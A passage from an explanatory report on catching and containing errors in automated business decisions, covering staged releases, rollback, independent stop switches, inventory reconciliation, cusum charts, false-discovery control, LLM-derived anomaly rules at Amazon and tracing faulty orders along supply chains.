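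To test a change on past data, the platform runs the new version on yesterday's orders without acting on the results, then compares its decisions with the old ones. An update to the face-matching software that would have suspended 3,000 couriers instead of 300 would stand out immediately. To find subtler errors, people should examine a random sample of the decisions that changed. Suppose an update alters 20,000 of five million decisions and gets 5,000 of those wrong. A sample of 100 altered decisions would contain about 25 errors, while a sample of 100 from all five million would probably contain none of the 5,000.

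However, yesterday's data can't show how people will react to a new rule. If the rule pays less for long trips, couriers may start to refuse them, but the old records contain only their responses to the old pay. The platform needs a live trial to find out.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the platform might use the new version for 1% of decisions on the first day, 10% on the second and half on the third. If the platform makes 5 million decisions a day and a fault makes one in 50 wrong, the fault causes 1,000 errors on the first day instead of 100,000. When decisions affect each other, the stages should follow natural boundaries, such as cities. Couriers in one city compete for the same orders, so the platform could learn more about a new dispatch rule by trying it in one small city than by trying it on a random 1% of couriers everywhere.

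Rare errors are hard to detect in a small release stage. With 300 suspensions a day across the platform, a 1% stage includes only three. If the update causes ten times as many, the platform will see about 30 and notice within a day. If it causes 10% more, detecting the increase would take about 260 days at the usual statistical standards, even if the platform knew the normal rate exactly. No company will wait that long, so somebody also has to audit a sample of suspensions after the full release. Some faults also appear only under full load, such as the jam that formed when huge numbers of AWS servers requested leases at once.

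A company can also limit a fault's reach permanently by dividing a system into separate parts. Make Tech Easier reports that after the 2017 outage, AWS sped up work to split one of the affected systems into smaller units, called cells. A failure would then affect a smaller area, and engineers could practise recovery on one cell at a time. The delivery platform could run each region on its own copy of the dispatch software and never update all the copies on the same day.

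Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measurement, such as the share of late deliveries, crosses a set limit. At full release, the fault that affects one decision in 50 causes about 70 errors a minute. Rolling back after ten minutes limits the total to about 700 errors, compared with 25,000 if a team needs six hours to find the cause. The limit needs some margin, which control charts can help to set. Otherwise, a rainstorm that delays every courier will trigger a rollback of a good update.

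Rolling back a faulty version restores the software but does not undo the decisions that version has already made, such as sending orders to suppliers and closing couriers' accounts. The platform needs a list of all these decisions so that it can reopen the accounts and cancel any orders that can still be cancelled. Cancelling thousands of orders at once may itself cause a bullwhip effect.

### A stop that works

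Sometimes the platform has no good earlier version to return to, because the fault is old or comes from a vendor. Somebody then has to stop the software, and the platform must have decided in advance what replaces it. Dispatch could fall back on a simple rule that sends the nearest free courier, stock orders could repeat last week's quantities, and suspensions could wait for a person to decide. Each function needs its own off switch, because the platform makes about 3,500 decisions a minute. Stopping everything for an hour because of a fault in the face-matching software would hold up more than 200,000 decisions, nearly all of them unrelated to the fault.

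The means of stopping automated decisions must not depend on the system that has failed. During the 2017 outage, AWS couldn't update its public status page in time because the page relied on the broken storage service. In October 2025, AWS customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The support centre had switched to another region as planned, but a system that checks accounts returned invalid responses and locked out legitimate users.

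Drills reveal such dependencies before an emergency. They should include the restart, because releasing an hour's waiting orders at once may overwhelm a platform's couriers and software. After the October outage, AWS announced new tests for the recovery process that had stalled. The shift manager also needs authority to use the switch without first reaching a director.

### When the delay isn't worth it

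Together, the controls before full release delay a change by about four days. If the average change saves the platform $500 a day and the review costs $200, checking a change costs $2,200 in all. If one change in 100 would cause a $1 million failure and the controls prevent 80% of such failures, they save an average of $8,000 per change. If the worst likely failure would cost only $50,000, they save $400, which is less than the checking costs. The full procedure therefore makes sense for changes with a wide reach, while a quick approval is enough for a minor change such as a new label on one screen.

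Urgent repairs are harder, because leaving a wrong map in use for four more days prolongs the detours. One employee should be able to restore an earlier, tested version alone at any hour. A second person should still review any new repair, even at night, because tired engineers working under pressure make mistakes.

The main advantage of reviewing changes is that there are few of them, but AI coding tools may increase their number. The security consultant Lukasz Olejnik warned in Rogelberg's report that producing more code faster may disrupt how companies check and release it. If the platform's 40 changes a day became 400, reviewing each for two hours would take 100 people instead of ten. Managers would be tempted to cut each review to twelve minutes so that ten people could still do them all, and the approvers would then face similar time pressure to the reviewer who has 96 seconds for a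 suspension. The platform could avoid this by limiting how many far-reaching changes its teams may release in a day, even if some finished code has to wait.

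## Detecting errors that travel between companies

A retailer can review changes to its own software but not to its suppliers' or customers'. If a wholesaler loads a faulty catalogue, the factory that supplies it sees only the resulting orders, which look like any others.

### Why a wrong order looks normal

Companies often know little about their supply chain beyond their direct customers and suppliers, and outside databases fill only some of the gaps. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) used language models to extract supply links between semiconductor companies from the companies' homepages. About 78% of these links were missing from S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. The homepages were also incomplete, since the database listed more customers for Samsung than the homepages did.

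Delays also separate an error from its effects. If the four companies in the umbrella chain each order once a week, the till's 100 false sales take about two weeks to affect the orders that reach the factory. If each delivery takes two weeks, the extra umbrellas take another six weeks to reach the shop. By then, the shop's staff may have forgotten that the till malfunctioned.

The error grows as it moves up the chain, but it doesn't become easier to spot, because ordinary variation grows too. If the shop's weekly sales have a standard deviation of 100 umbrellas, the false sales amount to one standard deviation. The distributor orders 173 extra umbrellas as a result, but its orders already have a standard deviation of about 180 in the model described earlier. The factory therefore has no better chance of noticing the error than the shop, and unlike the shop, it can't check the shelf.

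Real events can also look like errors. For example, a sudden jump in stock may reflect a promotion that most of the company hasn't heard about yet, according to *AI agents shouldn’t run your supply chain*, a TechRadar opinion article by an employee of the tracking-technology vendor Wiliot.

### Checking records against the shelf

Reconciliation means comparing a record with separate evidence, such as a physical count, a delivery or a bank payment. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) compared about 140,000 stock records with physical counts in 11 shops of a British grocery chain. It found that 64.7% of the records were wrong, with 39.4% showing too much stock and 25.3% too little. On average, the shops' previous count had been about 151 days earlier.

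DeHoratius and Raman's older study, *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, found that 65% of nearly 370,000 records at another retailer were wrong, almost the same share. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in accuracy and differences between shops for only 2.7%. A retailer that can't count everything should therefore probably use product category to choose what to count.

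Errors that overstate stock are particularly hard to notice. If the system shows six umbrellas on an empty shelf, nobody can buy one, so the recorded count never falls and the software never reorders. The supplier sees fewer orders and may conclude that customers have lost interest.

Rekik and colleagues tested the effect of correcting stock records by comparing two similar shops. They tossed a coin to choose one for a full count and compared sales in both shops for two months before and after. The count raised sales by about 11%, and the whole gain came from products whose stock the system had overstated. Products with accurate records gained nothing, so the tidying that accompanied the count probably wasn't the reason. But with only one shop in each group, a local event such as roadworks outside the other shop could explain part of the difference. ECR Retail Loss' *Fix Broken Inventory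 Records to Grow Sales by 11%* also mentions an earlier study of eight retailers that put the possible gain at 4–8%, which may be a safer guide.

Corrections can introduce new errors. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study in which the procedures for correcting discrepancies had caused about 80% of them. If a count changes a record by a large amount, a second person should repeat the count before the software orders anything.

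Software can help decide which shelves to count. *Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate* describes a system that keeps a probability for each possible stock level and updates it after every sale or delivery. Suppose 10% of shelves with six recorded umbrellas are empty, and a stocked shelf sells one umbrella a day on average. If sales are random, a stocked shelf has a 5% chance of going three days without a sale. After three days without a sale, the probability that the shelf is empty rises from 10% to about 69%, and after five days to 94%. An employee can then check that shelf months before the next full count.

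### Records that contradict each other

Consistency rules look for records that can't all be true. A warehouse can't ship more umbrellas than it had in stock and received, for instance, and a lorry can't arrive before it leaves. For each product, the basic rule is

closing stock = opening stock + received − sold − returned to the supplier − thrown away.

A computer can apply such rules to every record at almost no cost. The rules produce few false alarms as long as they allow for delays in data entry. If a warehouse unloads a lorry at 23:50 but doesn't record the delivery until 00:10, it may appear to have shipped goods it didn't have.

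However, companies often check that an order, a delivery note and an invoice match before they pay, and matching records can still be wrong. In the example of the retailer that ordered 400 boxes of umbrellas instead of 400 umbrellas, all three documents list 400 boxes. Matching them would confirm that the supplier delivered what the software ordered, but not that the shop needed it. The retailer would do better with a rule that blocks orders for a product whenever its box size changes, until somebody confirms the quantity.

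The 100 false sales would pass the stock rule too, because the till subtracts them from the stock record as well.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Control charts detect unusual values rather than impossible ones. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, plots a measurement such as a product's daily orders and raises an alarm if a point is more than three standard deviations from the mean. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that ordinary variation causes one false alarm every 370 points on average. The gaps between false alarms vary a lot, and half are shorter than about 257 points.

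Three-sigma limits are slow to detect a small but lasting change, because the chart judges each point separately. A cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, adds up the evidence from successive points. To detect an increase, it calculates

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *k*),

where *y*ₜ is the latest deviation from the mean in standard deviations. The constant *k* is usually half the shift that the company wants to detect. With *k* = 0.5, an ordinary day lowers the sum by 0.5 on average until it reaches zero. If orders rise by one standard deviation and stay there, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and passes a typical limit of 5 after about ten days. A matching sum detects decreases.

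The table, based on *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, shows the average number of points before each chart raises an alarm.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | Cusum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a chart with *k* set to half the target shift detects that shift faster than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms. Three-sigma charts detect large shifts slightly faster, so companies often run both kinds.

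An alarm does not reliably show when a problem began. In one example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the mean rises starting with the eighth of 15 values. No value crosses the three-sigma limits, but the cumulative sum (cusum) raises an alarm at the twelfth. An investigator who counted back to the point where the cusum last left zero would date the change to the second value, six values too early.

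The figures in the table assume that the company knows the normal mean and variation and that the points are independent. Orders based on a ten-week average aren't independent, because one unusual week affects the average for the next nine. The company can partly correct for this by charting the difference between each order and its forecast. Neither chart is likely to catch the 100 false sales at the till, because a single point one standard deviation from the mean adds only 0.5 to the cusum.

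### Watching 100,000 products

If a retailer puts three-sigma limits on the daily orders of 100,000 products, it gets about 270 false alarms a day. Investigating each for ten minutes would take 45 hours. Wider limits reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

One solution is to group products, which works well for shared errors but badly for isolated ones. With 500 categories of 200 products each, the retailer would get one or two false alarms a day. Suppose a faulty catalogue raises the orders of all 200 products in a category by one standard deviation. If the products normally vary independently and by similar amounts, the category's total rises by √200, or about 14, of its own standard deviations, which is easy to detect. But if a single product's orders rise by ten standard deviations, the category's total rises by only 0.7 standard deviations.

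For single products, the retailer can limit the proportion of alarms that are false, known as the false-discovery rate. In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method. The retailer first calculates a *p*-value for each product, the chance that ordinary variation would produce a reading at least as extreme. It sorts the *m* products from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and finds the last one for which

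*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ *q* × *i*/*m*,

where *i* is the product's place in the list and *q* is the acceptable share of false alarms. It then flags that product and all those before it. If 50 of the 100,000 products have very large errors and *q* is 10%, the method flags about 55 products, of which five or six are false alarms. Three-sigma limits would flag about 320, including the 270 false ones. The method in effect raises the limit to about four standard deviations, so it misses some smaller errors. If 500 products had large errors, the limit would fall to about 3.5.

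Shops can also be compared with each other. *Near-Optimal Entrywise Anomaly Detection for Low-Rank Matrices with Sub-Exponential Noise* (Farias, Li and Peng, 2020) arranges sales in a table with a row for each shop and a column for each product. Because shops have similar sales patterns, the method can estimate how much of each product a shop should sell and flag products that sell suspiciously little, perhaps because the shelf is empty. On data from a large retailer, it scored 19% higher than an established method on a standard measure of accuracy.

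The user of this method sets a maximum false-positive rate, which is the share of normal cases that the method flags. This differs from the false-discovery rate, which is the share of flagged cases that are normal. With 10 million combinations of shop and product, even a 1% false-positive rate could mean about 100,000 false alarms.

### Amazon's detection rules

*LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (Zhang and Jain, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the stock of individual products every week. Amazon's earlier method worked well for whole categories but poorly for single products, whose figures vary much more. Statistical methods also tend to flag improvements, such as a sharp fall in the share of products out of stock.

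The researchers had several language models look at charts of past stock data and label each product as normal or anomalous, with reasons. They accepted a label only if all the models agreed, and human experts reviewed samples. Another model then wrote explicit rules based on the labels and revised them repeatedly. One rule flags any product whose stock measure reaches 80. The researchers tested the rules on 10,000 other products with about a year of data each, including 892 labelled anomalies.

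| Method | Anomalies found | Flags that were correct | Time for 10,000 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's category-level method | 84% | 80% | 21 minutes |
| Anomaly Transformer, a neural network | 90% | 72% | 7 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a language model | 95% | 97% | 5 hours |
| The learned rules | 91% | 93% | 4 seconds |

The rules were slightly less accurate than Claude but thousands of times faster. Checking 100 million products one after another would take the rules about twelve hours and Claude almost six years. The language models also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same data. During a holiday week, when demand rose for many products, the rules held up better than conventional models trained on the same labels.

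The test probably makes both the rules and the language models look better than they are, because language models also produced the labels. It measures how often they agree with those labels rather than how often they find mistakes, and an anomaly may be a real surge in demand.

As with the example platform's screen, precision depends on how common the errors are. Anomalies made up 8.9% of the test products. If they made up 0.5%, about 59% of the rules' flags would be false positives.

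### Telling a mistake from real demand

A supplier can check whether a surge in orders reflects real demand by comparing orders with sales to consumers. A real surge in demand would also raise sales. If shops received 4,000 umbrellas and sold 400, the other 3,600 must still be in stock or have gone missing. Shops may stock up before a promotion, so the supplier also needs to know when promotions are planned.

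If orders fluctuate too much over a longer period, the supplier can look for the company where the fluctuations grow. Long and colleagues define the ratio for company *k* in the chain as

*B*ₖ = Var(*q*ₖ)/Var(*q*ₖ₋₁),

where *q*ₖ is the company's orders over time and *q*ₖ₋₁ the orders it receives, or consumer sales in the case of the shop. Suppose the ratios are 1.5 for the shop, 1.4 for the wholesaler, 6 for the distributor and 1.5 for the factory. Someone should then inspect the distributor's ordering software. If consumers buy exactly the same amount every week, the shop's ratio would require dividing by zero, so Long and colleagues count any variation in its orders as amplification.

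This measure detects changes slowly because variances are hard to estimate from a few weeks of data. If two companies' orders varied equally and independently, a ratio calculated from 13 weeks of data could easily be anywhere between 0.3 and 3.3. Orders in a chain aren't independent, which narrows the range, but a company would still need many months to detect a moderate change. The ratio also misses constant errors, such as software adding 200 umbrellas to every order, because they change the average but not the variance.

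Replaying a decision is much faster. The company feeds the original inputs of a suspicious order back into the system, perhaps 30 times. If conventional software produces a different order, the record probably lacks an input, such as the catalogue version. If a language-model agent ordered 1,800 umbrellas but orders about 1,000 in 29 of 30 replays, the original order was probably a fluke and the company should ask the supplier to reduce it. But replay can't find an error that the system makes every time, such as confusing boxes with umbrellas and ordering 400 boxes instead of 400 umbrellas.

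### Tracing an error to its source

To trace an error, investigators need each order to have its own number and to refer to the records behind it, such as the customer's order and the till file. Suppose the factory questions order D-88 for 1,173 umbrellas. The distributor's log lists the wholesaler's order W-51 as the reason for D-88, and W-51 was based on the shop's order R-20. The shop's log links R-20 to a till file with 100 sales at 2:14 in the morning, when the shop was closed.

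The companies can test this explanation by recalculating the orders without the false sales. If the distributor's order falls from 1,173 to 1,000, the false sales explain the whole increase. The companies can then search for other orders that relied on the same till file. An agent's orders are harder to recalculate because its answers vary, so the company has to replay them many times with and without the false sales and compare the averages.

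Companies can use batch numbers to trace goods. If a factory made extra umbrellas as part of batch 417, its customers can find that batch and stop sending it further down the chain. The batch number doesn't show why the factory decided to make them, so the factory also has to record which orders each batch was meant to fill.

Errors become harder to trace if one company keeps poor records. A distributor might combine orders from twelve wholesalers into one and save only the total. The factory would then have to ask the distributor about each wholesaler's order, and the goods may arrive before it has the answers.

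Statistics can suggest where to look when identifiers are missing. *DACRI* (2026) compares five detectors that monitor supply-chain indicators such as the availability of spare parts, each set to give no more than one false alarm a month. It then estimates which indicators influence others after a delay, partly by testing whether one indicator's past values help predict another. If wholesalers' orders regularly rise two weeks before the factory's, the first rise may cause the second, but a holiday could also affect the two at different times.

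### How much damage occurs before the software stops

The number of wrong orders depends on how quickly a company detects the error and how quickly it can stop:

wrong orders = order rate × (time to detect + time to stop).

Suppose a fault causes 200 wrong orders a day, each costing $15 to correct, and shifts a daily measurement by one standard deviation. A three-sigma chart takes an average of 44 days to detect the shift. If stopping the software takes another day, the company places 9,000 wrong orders, which cost $135,000 to correct. A cusum chart that detects the shift in ten days reduces this to 2,200 orders and $33,000. Stopping the software within an hour instead of a day would save only about $2,900 more.

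Stopping an agent can take longer than detecting an obvious error. An agent that places 60 wrong orders an hour will have placed five if an alarm sounds after five minutes. The total reaches 365 if nobody can stop the agent for another six hours, but at most 15 if a manager can stop it within ten minutes of the alarm. Gieger and Metzger write that the time needed to detect a disruption, decide what to do and act has shrunk from days to minutes. If companies use that speed to place orders more often, they also have to detect and stop errors faster to keep the damage the same.

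More frequent measurements can reveal large errors sooner. If sales are equally variable at every hour, an error of ten times the daily standard deviation is about twice the hourly standard deviation, which a cusum chart detects in about four hours. However, the chart would then give a false alarm about every 19 days instead of every 465.

The formula leaves out suppliers further up the chain, who may still be increasing production in response to the earlier orders until the retailer tells them which orders were wrong.

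### What companies gain from sharing data

Shared sales data can make small errors much easier to detect. Suppose a fault adds 90 umbrellas to each of the distributor's weekly orders, which have a standard deviation of 180. The shift is half a standard deviation, so the factory's cusum needs about 38 weeks to detect it, and by then the distributor has ordered 3,420 extra umbrellas. If the factory can use consumer sales to predict most of the ordinary variation, leaving a standard deviation of 45, the same fault is a shift of two standard deviations. The cusum then needs about four weeks, and the excess is 360 umbrellas. The improvement would probably be smaller with real data, since sales won't explain every change in orders.

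The studies by Rekik and colleagues and by Zhang and Jain each used one company's records, so they can't show how much separate companies would gain by combining theirs. Companies also have good reasons to be careful about sharing records. A supplier that saw a shop's detailed sales figures would know how badly the shop needs the supplier's umbrellas, which could weaken the shop's position in price negotiations.

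*ICBAC* (2026) proposes using federated learning to improve detection without exchanging raw data. Each group of companies trains a model on its own records to recognise unusual access to shared data, then shares only the model updates. This could help each group notice mistakes or misuse by its members, but it doesn't compare one company's sales with another's orders. Somebody would still need both figures to find umbrellas that a shop ordered but didn't sell.

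Competition law limits sharing as well. In the EU, competitors that exchange planned prices or quantities may be breaking the law. Two supermarkets that tell the same brewery about their next promotions aren't exchanging plans directly, but the brewery must not pass one supermarket's plans to the other. Totals of past sales are usually less sensitive. An independent data service could also compare the companies' records and send only an alert to those affected.

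Some companies will also want to hide their errors. If the umbrella supplier admits that it changed the box size without telling anyone, it may have to pay for the return of 3,600 umbrellas. Contracts could charge a company less for errors it reports within two days than for those its partners discover. The discount would slightly weaken the incentive to prevent errors, but it would give the supplier a reason to report its mistake before the factory buys more fabric.

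Companies can start by sharing very little data. The shop could send the factory just its weekly sales totals for each product. Even if the totals arrived a week late, the factory would detect the 90 extra umbrellas in about five weeks instead of four. Without the totals, it would need 38 weeks.
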